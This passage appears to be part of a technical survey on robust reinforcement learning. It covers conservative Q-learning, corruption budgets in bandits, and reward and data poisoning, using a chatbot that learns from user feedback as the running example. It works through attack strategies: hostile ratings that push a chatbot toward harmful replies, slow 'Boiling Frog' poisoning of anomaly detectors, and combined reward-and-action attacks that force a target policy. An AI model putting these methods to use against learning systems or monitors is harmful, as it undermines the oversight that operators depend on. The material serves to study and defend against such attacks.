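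Treating a conversation as one action is difficult in practice because the agent has to rank plans for the whole exchange before it knows what the user will write, and the user may decide how long the exchange lasts. KL penalties raise the same issue, because the divergence over a conversation is the expected sum of the divergences for individual replies. A limit of 0.1 nats per reply allows 10 nats over a hundred replies, which is enough to make certain an event that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference policy.

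### Pessimism when data are scarce

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try an action to check its estimate of the action's value. An agent that picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose actions that look good because of a few lucky results. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, agents that learn by interaction often explore through optimism, which means inflating uncertain estimates. Offline methods instead lower uncertain estimates, which keeps the agent close to behaviour that the data cover well.

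*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a simple version for a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1. It subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward:

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is how often action a appears in the data, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose a chatbot's logs contain 1,000 plain greetings with an average reward of 0.6, 1,000 compliments averaging 0.7 and five jokes averaging 0.9. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for the greetings and compliments and 0.69 for the jokes. The adjusted values are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.21, so the chatbot chooses compliments.

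If the confidence intervals hold, the chosen action is worse than any alternative by at most twice that alternative's penalty. The chatbot may miss a joke that really is worth 0.9, but it can't do much worse than any action with plenty of data. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows why this matters over many steps. A method that relies on its raw estimates needs data that cover every policy it might choose. With two choices at each of 20 steps and no two paths meeting, there are about a million possible paths, too many for any dataset of reasonable size to cover. A pessimistic method needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

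*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proved that, in environments with a linear structure, a pessimistic method comes close to the best result that any method could guarantee from the same data. The gap depends on the number of features and the episode length. Pessimism is still standard in current theory, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that subtracts a pessimistic penalty at every update.

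### Conservative Q-learning

Counting is not practical when an agent sees camera images or whole conversations, because almost every state is new. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also note that earlier attempts to estimate a neural network's uncertainty had generally performed poorly. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a term to the loss that the network minimises:

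α · ( average Q under μ − average Q under the data ) + ½ · (ordinary Q-learning error)².

Here μ is a policy that favours the actions with the highest current Q-value estimates, and α sets the strength of the new term. Minimising the loss lowers Q-values for actions that are more likely under μ than in the data, and raises them for actions that are less likely.

For a single decision, the loss has an exact minimum:

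Q(a) = average reward of a − α · ( μ(a)/π_D(a) − 1 ),

where π_D(a) is the action's share of the data. Suppose greetings make up 60% of the logs, compliments 39% and jokes 1%, while μ tells jokes half the time and divides the rest equally. With α = 0.01, the estimate for a joke falls by 0.49, and the other two estimates rise by less than 0.01. If jokes averaged 0.9 in the logs, their value is now 0.41. As the policy turns away from jokes, the ratio shrinks and the reduction shrinks with it.

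Some individual estimates are slightly too high, but the average under μ falls by 0.24. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. Leaving out the part that raises Q-values would make every individual estimate a lower bound, but would lower the policy's estimated value more than necessary. Kumar and colleagues expect CQL to be less cautious than robust Markov decision processes because it does not lower every estimate.

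CQL is also closely related to a reference-policy penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that it maximises the return in a model built from the data, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average of

Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/π_D(a) − 1 ).

This sum is the chi-squared divergence from the learned policy to the policy that produced the data. It penalises actions that are rare in the data much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the learned policy chooses an action half the time, cutting that action's share of the data from 1% to 0.01% raises the chi-squared divergence about a hundredfold, from around 24 to 2,500, but raises the KL divergence by only 2.3 nats.

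In tests, the method's advantage was largest on difficult datasets. The table gives scores averaged over four training runs and normalised so that 100 is roughly an expert's performance. "Explicit constraint" is the best result from three earlier methods that directly kept the policy close to the data.

| Task and data | Imitation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Explicit constraint | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
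| Running cheetah, expert data | 107.0 | −1.9 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| Walker, mediocre data | 6.6 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Walker, random and expert data | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant in a medium-sized maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

When the data came from one policy, CQL did about as well as the best earlier method. It did much better when the data mixed good and bad behaviour, or when the agent had to combine parts of different attempts to get through a maze. Most of the earlier methods had to estimate the policy that produced the data, which is hard when there were several. CQL doesn't need that estimate. But on the pen task, imitation did better than CQL.

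Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL's estimates with the returns its policies earned on three tasks. The estimates were too low on all three, as intended, while other methods tended to overestimate. The main proofs assume that the learner can represent every value exactly, and the extensions to neural networks rely on a simplified theory of how networks learn. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a similar gap between theory and practice for other pessimistic algorithms, whose practical versions replace the steps on which the guarantees depend.

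CQL uses the policy that produced the data as its reference, whether or not that policy is trusted. If last year's chatbot often insulted people and hostile users rewarded it, the logs will contain many rewarded insults, and CQL will do little to lower their estimated value. An attacker who adds false records can both raise an action's average reward and reduce its penalty. Because CQL's pessimism only addresses missing data, protecting against false data requires a separate defense.

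## Bounding the adversary's total influence

The most direct defence against false data is to limit its effect on what the agent learns. An agent that starts out knowing little must change its policy a lot, so a large change is a sign of harm only if false data caused it. Methods that bound the adversary's total influence let genuine data change the policy without restriction. They guarantee that the reward lost to an attack grows only with the amount of false data.

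Unlike an update limit, a guarantee based on a corruption budget also covers slow attacks, because the budget counts the total corruption over all rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who shifts every reward by 0.01 for 10,000 rounds uses 100 units of corruption. An attacker who quickly changes 100 rewards from 1 to 0 uses the same amount, so the same bound applies to both. The designer does not need to recognise the attack, have a trusted policy or decide in advance which behaviours are dangerous.

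### The corruption budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the budget for multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among A actions and there are no states. Each action has a fixed average reward. In round t, the adversary may replace the true reward r_t(a) with a false one, r′_t(a), and the total corruption is

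C = Σ over t of [ max over a of | r′_t(a) − r_t(a) | ].

The aim is to limit regret to the usual regret on clean data plus a term proportional to C. Clean regret typically grows like √K over K rounds, so the target bound is of order √K + C.

Over K = 10,000 rounds, √K is 100, so a budget of C = 100 brings the bound to 200, or 0.02 per round. If C stays at 100 while K grows to a million, the bound per round falls to about 0.001. But if an adversary completely falsifies 5% of rounds, C grows with K, from 500 after 10,000 rounds to 50,000 after a million. The bound per round then falls only from 0.06 to 0.051, and it can never fall below 0.05. A public chatbot with a steady share of hostile users has this problem unless its operator can filter out their feedback before the chatbot learns from it.

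Schlisselberg and colleagues note that the best known bounds for corrupted environments also grow in proportion to K if an adversary fully controls even one state or one step in every episode. They therefore modelled a fixed number of vulnerable steps instead of a total budget.

Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 on average.

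That example scores the learner on true rewards, which is the right standard for feigned anger because the operator gains nothing by pleasing someone who is pretending. Some papers score the learner on the corrupted rewards instead, and their bounds can look better. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives a bound of order U + √(UC), where U is the regret on clean data. With U = 100 and C = 500, this is about 324 instead of 600. The two scores can differ by as much as C, so the smaller figure does not contradict the lower bound.

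### Widening the confidence intervals

A small attack can do lasting damage because efficient learners make their most important decisions early. Active arm elimination, a standard bandit method, tries the actions in turn and records each one's average reward. After n tries of an action, it draws a confidence interval around the average with radius

√( ln(2AK/δ) / n ),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Once one action's interval lies entirely above another's, the learner drops the lower action for good.

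Suppose a chatbot chooses between a compliment, which earns 0.8 on average, and a plain greeting, which earns 0.4. With K = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and honest feedback, the chatbot would eliminate the greeting after about 340 tries of each. Now suppose attackers supply the feedback for the first 110 rounds, scoring every compliment 0 and every greeting 1. After 55 tries of each, the compliment averages 0, the greeting averages 1, and the radius is just under 0.5, so the chatbot eliminates the compliment. It never tries a compliment again, so it cannot discover its mistake. The attackers have used about 77 units of corruption, and the chatbot loses almost 4,000 units of reward.

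Lykouris and colleagues' first remedy is to add C/n to the radius. False rewards that total C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the wider interval contains the true average whenever the ordinary interval would have on clean data. If the designer assumes C = 100, the radius after 55 tries is about 2.3. Two averages can differ by at most 1, so the learner cannot eliminate anything yet. Honest feedback eventually outweighs the false scores, and the learner drops the greeting after about 1,380 tries of each option. Its regret is about 550.

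The wider intervals that come with a larger assumed budget reduce reward even when nobody attacks. On clean data, they delay eliminating the greeting from about 340 tries to about 1,120, which raises the regret from 136 to about 450.

### Running learners at several assumed levels

To avoid choosing C in advance, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂K copies of the elimination method side by side. In each round, the learner picks copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and updates only that copy with the result. On average, copy 7 runs in one round out of 128, so an attack of 77 units adds only about 0.6 units of corruption to its data. But it also learns slowly, and until it has reached a conclusion, the learner mostly follows the faster copies, which may be wrong.

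Slower copies can correct faster ones. When a slow copy eliminates an action, every faster copy drops it too. If a fast copy has wrongly dropped the compliment and a slow copy then eliminates the greeting, the fast copy has no actions left, and the learner uses an action that survives in a slower copy. This method's regret grows with C multiplied by other terms. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) describes a method that also needs no knowledge of C, and whose corruption term is added to the clean regret instead of multiplying it.

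Elimination works badly when a reward is many steps away, because an agent that picks at random among its surviving actions almost never reaches it. In their 2019 paper on episodes with corrupted rewards and transitions, Lykouris and colleagues therefore combined elimination with optimism about uncertain actions. Their bound was of order (1 + C)√K + C². Chen and colleagues removed the product of C and √K but kept C², and left open whether a bound linear in C was possible.

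Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, achieved a regret bound of order √K + C for a learner that knows C. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the same order without that knowledge. Their method runs several learners, each built to withstand a different total amount of corruption. Over 10,000 episodes, these totals might be about 100, 200, 400 and so on. A learner that assumes twice as much corruption runs half as often, so each has to withstand about the same amount in the episodes it plays.

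The method then compares the learners' average rewards. A learner that assumes less corruption is less cautious, so it should do at least as well as the others if its assumption is correct. If it does significantly worse, the true corruption probably exceeds what it assumed, and the method drops that learner and restarts from the next level.

The table compares the bounds over 10,000 episodes, with each episode's reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the environment. A bound above 10,000 guarantees nothing, because no learner can lose more than that.

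| Work | Must know C? | Order of the bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | (1 + C)√K + C² | 1,200 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues | No | √K + C² | 200 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | √K + C | 110 | 200 | 600 |
| Wei and colleagues | No | √K + C | 110 | 200 | 600 |

The omitted factors matter in practice. The full corruption term in Wu and colleagues' bound is C times the number of states times the number of actions. With ten states, two actions and C = 500, that term is 10,000, so even the best of these bounds no longer guarantees anything.

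### When the adversary sees the action first

Wei and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses its corruption before it knows what the learner will do. Hostile users of a chatbot have an advantage that this model leaves out, because they read the reply before they react to it. An attacker who moves second can save its budget for the rounds where corruption does the most damage, and can wait until a randomising learner has made its choice.

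Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the difference for bandits. If the learner knows C, widened intervals still work, but the corruption term is of order AC, and no method can do better. Wu and colleagues explain in their slides where the factor A comes from. An adversary with a budget of C can make any action look bad for about C tries. A learner that tries all A actions that often loses about C on each, or about AC in total, while one that gives up on an action sooner might be discarding the best one.

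A learner that does not know C faces a harder limit. Suppose a plain greeting earns 0.4 and a joke earns 0, and a learner's regret over 10,000 clean rounds is about 100. Each joke loses 0.4, so the learner tells at most about 250 of them. Now suppose jokes really earn 0.8, but an attacker changes the reward for every joke to 0. The learner receives the same feedback, so it again tells at most about 250 jokes and loses 0.4 in each of the other 9,750 rounds. The attacker has changed the rewards by a total of about 200 and caused a loss of about 3,900.

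The attack needs little corruption because an efficient learner rarely tries inferior actions, and so collects little evidence about them for an attacker to falsify. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that any learner with near-optimal regret on clean data can suffer regret proportional to K once C reaches about √K. They add that a learner with a clean regret of K^0.75 might tolerate more. Over 10,000 rounds, that learner would lose about 1,000 units of reward on clean data instead of 100, and the attack above would need about ten times as much corruption.

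This limit is consistent with the result of Wei and colleagues, because their adversary has to commit before the learner acts and their budget counts the largest change to any policy's reward, including policies the learner did not use. An attacker who cannot tell when the next joke is coming has to falsify the joke's reward in every round, which would use about 8,000 units in the example.

A designer who faces the stronger adversary therefore has to supply an upper bound on C. Because the learner never observes the true rewards, this bound has to come from outside knowledge, such as an estimate of how many fake accounts an attacker could afford. The method of He and colleagues can instead assume a budget of √K, which adds little to its clean regret but gives no protection against a larger attack. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial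 Attacks*, found an exception in which a simple greedy method is robust without knowing C, even though it never explores deliberately, provided the situations the agent meets are varied enough.

### Giving suspect data less weight

Real systems can rarely estimate each action's reward separately. In a linear contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round, and an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its d known features. The learner estimates the weights by regression. A false reward does the most damage when the action's features are unlike those of earlier actions, because there is little other data to offset it.

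He and colleagues therefore give an observation less weight when the learner was very uncertain about that action's reward. When C is known, their algorithm's regret is of order d√K + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For 10 features, 10,000 rounds and C = 100, this is about 2,000. An earlier method had a corruption term of dC√K, which gives a bound of about 101,000, too large to be useful over 10,000 rounds.

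*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) extends this rate to a harder problem, in which the true weights may also change arbitrarily from round to round. The usual methods for changing rewards divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. An attacker who moves second can wait for an action with a probability of 1%, and each unit of false reward is then multiplied by 100. Di and Gu replace that probability with a separate quantity for each action that controls how far a false reward can shift the estimates.

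Their bound of d√K + dC matches the known lower bounds up to logarithms. Its first term, which doesn't depend on C, is smaller than in the best earlier bound by a factor of √d, or ten times smaller with 100 features. But the learner has to know both C and the number of rounds. For a continuous range of actions, the number of candidates the method has to consider also grows exponentially with d, and nobody has yet found an efficient method with the same guarantee.

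Q-learning needs a different fix because it adds each new reward directly to its estimates, so one enormous false reward can ruin them. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) considers an adversary who, with probability ε, replaces each reward with a value of any size. The method keeps the history of rewards for each state and action and takes a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. It also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate.

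After K steps, the error in the Q-values is of order 1/√K + √ε. The first term is the usual rate for clean data. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid the second, so the estimates stop improving at a level set by ε, the share of false rewards. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces √ε from 0.1 to 0.01. As with filtered policy gradient, the adversary's budget is a proportion instead of a fixed total. But here the rewards it may replace are chosen at random, so it cannot concentrate on the most valuable moments. The trimmed mean also differs in needing a value for ε in advance.

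### Corrupted datasets

An offline agent cannot check a doubtful record by trying the action again. For a single decision, the offline counterpart of the widened interval is to subtract C/N(a) from an action's average reward, in addition to the usual penalty for missing data. If false rewards in a chatbot's logs could total 100 units, an action with 1,000 records loses a further 0.1 and an action with 200 records loses 0.5. The agent then prefers actions whose high average reward could not have come from false rewards alone.

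Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an adversary who may rewrite any ε fraction of the records, including their states and actions. They prove that in linear environments with d features, a shortfall of order dε is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the adversary alters only rewards. By contrast, some guarantees in robust supervised learning do not worsen as the number of features grows.

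A low overall corruption rate may be less safe than it sounds when the data is divided among many features. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over 20 features, each feature has 500. An adversary who can alter 1% of the records can put all 100 false ones on the same feature, where they make up 20% of the evidence.

### What an attacker can force

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied the same question from the attacker's side. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, they asked when an attacker who sits between an agent and its environment can make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker may alter the agent's rewards, its actions or both, but only when the agent departs from the target policy. Otherwise the attacker would have to keep intervening just as much after the agent had learned that policy.

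If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot always succeed by altering rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues give an example with two states and two steps. Staying in the first state earns 0.25 per step, staying in the second earns 0.6, and moving between them earns 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5. Even if the attacker lowers the moving reward to 0, an agent that moves and then stays earns 0.6, because the attacker may not change the reward for staying.

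Altering actions alone fails too. The attacker can turn the move into a stay, but the agent then earns 0.5 either way, so it has no reason to prefer the target policy. These results show only that some targets are unachievable in some environments. When the agent makes only one decision, as when a chatbot chooses an opening, an attacker can often succeed by scoring every other choice 0.

An attacker who combines the two methods can force any target policy. Whenever the agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. In the example, trying to move now earns 0 and leaves the agent in the first state, where staying earns 0.25, so the total is half what the target policy earns. The attacker does not need to know how the environment works.

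The attacker needs on the order of √K interventions against any learner with the usual √K regret, because such a learner soon stops departing from the policy that looks best. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 interventions in 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in a million, so the share of episodes under attack falls from 1% to 0.1%. Rangi and colleagues use Chen and colleagues' bound of √K + C² to show that no attack can reliably succeed with a lower order of interventions. If rewards are unbounded, false rewards alone are enough, again with on the order of √K interventions.

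A learner that knows the valid range of rewards can block this last option by clipping rewards outside that range. Clipping does not stop the combined attack, but that attack requires the adversary to control what happens every time the learner departs from the target policy. Hostile users who supply 1% of a chatbot's feedback lack this control because they cannot change what happens in the other 99% of conversations.

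## Does a limit on each update limit the total change?

An update limit restricts only how far each policy can move from the one before it, so changes can still add up over many updates. For a chatbot with only two possible replies, we can calculate how far the policy can drift.

### From 1% to 99% in twenty updates

Suppose the chatbot chooses between a harmless reply and a harmful one, and picks the harmful one 1% of the time. An attacker controls the direction of every update. The operator requires the KL divergence from each new policy to the previous one to be at most 0.01 nats. If an update raises the probability of the harmful reply from p to q, the requirement is

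q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ 0.01.

Starting from p = 0.01, the largest permitted q is about 0.027. The first term is 0.027 · ln 2.7 ≈ 0.0268 and the second is 0.973 · ln(0.973/0.99) ≈ −0.0169, so they sum to about 0.01. Repeating the calculation from each new value gives 0.053, then 0.087, and so on.

| Updates | Probability of the harmful reply | Sum of the steps (nats) | Divergence from the first policy (nats) |
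| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 83% | 0.15 | 3.37 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.19 | 4.50 |

The twentieth update uses only a sixth of the divergence allowed, so the divergences of the individual updates add up to slightly less than 0.2 nats. The divergence between the end points is 0.99 · ln 99 − 0.01 · ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, more than twenty times that sum.

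If the operator had instead capped the divergence from the original policy at 0.2 nats, the attack would have stopped during the fourth update, with the probability of the harmful reply at about 12%. At a probability of 0.122, the two terms of the divergence are 0.305 and −0.105, which sum to 0.2. If the operator reverses the order of the policies and measures from the old policy to the new one, as TRPO does, the attack still takes 20 updates under the per-update limit, but a 0.2-nat cap from the original policy lets the harmful reply reach 22%.

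A tighter limit on each update only delays the attack. When a chatbot chooses between two actions, a small update with a KL divergence of δ nats moves the angle arcsin √p by about √(δ/2), where p is the probability of one action. Raising p from 1% to 99% moves this angle by 1.37. An update of 0.01 nats moves it by 0.071, so the attack takes about 19.4 updates. A limit of 0.0001 nats is a hundred times stricter, but it only increases the number of updates tenfold, to about 194. The KL divergences of these smaller updates add up to only 0.02 nats, although the chatbot ends in the same place. An operator who watched this running total would therefore find the slower attack less alarming.

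The example assumes that the attacker determines the direction of every update. If honest feedback determines 40% of them and moves the policy back just as far each time, the attack takes about 97 updates instead of 20. If honest feedback determined more than half, the chatbot would stay near its starting point. The long-run change therefore depends on the balance between the forces acting on the policy, which the update limit does not change.

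### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a week's traffic, then flags later traffic that does not fit them. An attacker at one site adds junk traffic to a route so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. The attacker can then flood the route without setting off an alarm.

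On clean data the detector missed 4% of such floods. It missed 24% when the attacker increased traffic on the chosen route by an average of 10% for one week. In a slower version, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from one week to the next. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can progress against a simpler detector. The detector keeps the average of the points it has accepted and accepts a new point only if it lies within a radius r of that average. The attacker wants to move the average until some malicious point falls inside the accepted region. The best strategy is to place each false point at the edge of the region, on the side facing the malicious point.

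If the detector always gives the current average the weight of n points, each false point moves the average by r/n. Each update is therefore strictly limited, but the total change is not, because i false points move the average by i/n radii. If the detector instead keeps all its past points, each new point counts for less than the last, and i false points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 100, moving the average by three radii takes 300 false points in the first case and at least 1,900 in the second. Moving it by ten radii takes 1,000 in the first case and about 2.2 million in the second. But a detector that keeps all its past points also becomes very slow to follow genuine changes in traffic, and following those changes was the reason for letting it learn continuously.

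Kloft and Laskov prove that if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. Each false point pulls the average towards a position one radius beyond its current one, while each honest point pulls it back towards where it started, more strongly as the displacement D grows. The two pulls balance when ν · 1 = (1 − ν) · D. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the average by about 0.05 radii, and with 20% by 0.25.

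This result assumes that honest data keep their original average and that the detector continues to accept them. If the detector has moved so far that it rejects honest points as anomalies, those points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that stops learning when its false alarm rate becomes too high.

### Hu and Duan's game

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked the general question of when a penalty on each update is enough. They study continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and no longer has access to the earlier ones. Their models predict labels instead of choosing actions, so the results do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. The penalty, however, does the same job as an update limit. After task t, the model's parameters w_t are the ones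 that minimise

loss on task t + ½ · (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}),

where the matrix H_t sets how expensive it is to move each parameter away from its previous value.

Hu and Duan treat the conflict as a zero-sum game. The attacker sees the current model and dataset, then alters the data to maximise the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it predicts across all tasks than the best possible model. The defender chooses H_t to minimise the excess risk. The defence succeeds if this risk is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

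Attacks differ in three ways, which together give four cases. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit. It is bounded if the average squared size of each alteration grows more slowly than T. It is shifted if the alterations have a non-zero average, so they push the data in some direction instead of only adding noise.

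| Frequency | Size of each attack | Shifted? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges if the defender checks for attacks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with a specially chosen penalty |

The first row is the most troubling, because it covers an attacker who makes a small change of constant size to every dataset. Hu and Duan prove that for some learning problems, no choice of H_t guarantees convergence against this attacker, even if H_t varies from task to task.

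### Why no penalty defeats a constant shift

The proof uses a model with one parameter. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of a true value, and the penalised update reduces to a weighted average:

new estimate = c · old estimate + (1 − c) · measurement.

The retention c lies between 0 and 1, and a heavier penalty makes it larger. Suppose the attacker adds a constant b to every measurement. Let m_t be the estimate's average error after t updates. Honest noise averages out, so

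m_t = c · m_{t−1} + (1 − c) · b.

Subtracting b from both sides gives m_t − b = c · (m_{t−1} − b). Each update therefore multiplies the distance between the error and the shift by c. If the estimate starts out correct,

m_t = b · (1 − cᵗ).

With a retention of c = 0.9, the error after the first update is only 10% of the shift. It reaches 65% after 10 updates, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, and 99% after 44. If the attacker then stops, recovery takes just as long, with about 35% of the error remaining after 10 honest updates and 1% after 44. Raising c to 0.99 slows both the damage and the recovery, so that each takes 459 updates to be 99% complete.

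A defender might hope to do better by changing the retention over time. Let P be the product of the retentions in all T updates, which is the weight that the starting estimate still has at the end. Then

final error = P · starting error + (1 − P) · b.

If P shrinks to zero, the model's starting error disappears, but the model moves by the full shift. If P settles at 0.3, the model moves by only 70% of the shift, but 30% of its starting error remains permanently, even without an attack. To guarantee convergence, the defender would need P to be both zero, to remove the starting error, and one, to keep out the shift. The penalty cannot treat shifted and honest measurements differently, because shifted measurements look exactly like honest measurements of a different value.

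Noise that averages zero is less dangerous. A model that gives every task equal weight divides the noise's variance by T, so the damage fades unless the attacker increases the variance at least as fast as T. This is why frequent unbounded noise also defeats the defence.

In the proof, the attacker shifts every task. If the attacker can shift only one task in ten, the same recursion gives a long-run average error of 0.1b. The result then resembles Kloft and Laskov's, with the error limited by the attacker's share of the data and the size of the shift. The update penalty affects only how quickly the average error reaches that level.

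### Is a large update an attack or a repair?

When attacks are rare but can be very large, the obvious defence is to reject any update that moves the model too far. Hu and Duan point out that this creates an "attribution dilemma", because a large update could be either an attack on a sound model or clean data correcting a model that earlier attacks have corrupted.

In the one-parameter model with c = 0.9 and a true value of 0, suppose past attacks have pushed the estimate to 1. An honest measurement of 0 then moves it to 0.9. If the estimate is instead correctly at 0, a false measurement of −1 moves it to −0.1. Both updates are −0.1, so a defender who looks only at their size will treat them alike. If the defender rejects both, the corrupted estimate stays at 1.

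Their solution, task-to-task verification, compares two successive updates in a way that cancels out the model's earlier state. With many parameters this takes a series of matrix calculations. With one parameter the score reduces to

| (w_t − w_{t−1}) − c · (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}) | / (1 − c),

and substituting the update rule shows that this is simply the difference between the last two measurements. Suppose two honest tasks in a row move the corrupted model from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. The updates are −0.1 and −0.09, and the score is zero, so the repair can go ahead. When the healthy model stays at 0 and then moves to −0.1, the score is 1.

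If the score is unusually high, the defender cannot tell which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the method undoes both updates. For linear models, Hu and Duan prove that K attacks over T tasks then leave an excess risk of order K²/T. The model therefore recovers as it trains on more tasks, but it needs 100 times as many to recover from ten attacks as from one.

Tests of the method used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, each divided into 100 tasks of 500 pictures. The attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. The defender raised an alarm whenever the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This caught every attack in both collections, and on CIFAR-100 the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. However, the attacks were large. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing each picture.

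A patient attacker would be much harder to catch. If honest measurements typically differ by 1 from one task to the next, an alarm set at 2.5 will almost never react to a shift that grows by 0.1 per task, even though the shift reaches 10 after 100 tasks. Such an attack is frequent and shifted, so it falls in the part of the table with no guarantee. Even if the defender could detect the attack, rejecting updates would not help. Hu and Duan note that when nearly all tasks are poisoned, a defender who discards every poisoned task has nothing left to learn from.

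When the noise is frequent but has no shift, the defender adjusts the penalty instead. The attacker does best by putting all the noise in the direction where the model is most sensitive, so the defender raises the penalty there until the model is equally sensitive in several directions. This speeds up learning under attack, both in theory and in tests on CIFAR-100.

### When a limit per round is enough

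A limit on the false data can limit the total error even when a limit on each update does not. In the one-parameter model, the error never exceeds the shift b, no matter how many times the attacker applies it, so repeating the attack doesn't help if b is too small to change a decision.

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on reward poisoning supplied the chatbot that learns from compliments, prove a version of this for Q-learning. Their attacker can change every reward by up to Δ, for ever. The most this can add to a Q-value is Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), so each estimate eventually stays within that distance of its correct value. The attacker can lower the best action's estimate and raise a rival's, so the agent still learns the right policy if

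Δ < (1 − γ) · g/2,

where g is the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q-values of the best action and the runner-up. The attacker's total influence over a million steps may be enormous, but it makes no lasting difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin.

For a chatbot that makes a single decision, with compliments worth 0.8 and plain greetings 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. For the same gap in a task where γ = 0.99, the threshold is only 0.002. The guarantee also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time in a standard way, so it does not cover an agent that keeps a constant rate to follow its users' changing tastes.

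Feigned anger can change a reward by 2, far above this threshold, which can never exceed half the range of rewards, or 1 on this scale. A limit on the share of false ratings is more useful. If a share ν of all ratings for each reply is false, a compliment averages 0.8(1 − ν) − ν and a greeting 0.4(1 − ν) + ν. If the chatbot averages its ratings over a long period, the greeting scores higher than the compliment only when ν exceeds one in six.

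Above the threshold, protection weakens gradually. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells in which the agent loses 0.1 per move and earns 1 for reaching the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. If Δ is below 0.0069, no attack can succeed in the long run. Above 0.132, a fixed attack, which always gives the same false reward for the same action in the same state, is certain to succeed eventually. At about 1, an adaptive attack, which also uses the agent's current Q-values, succeeds quickly. The theory does not determine what happens between 0.0069 and 0.132, but attacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments worked at 0.1.

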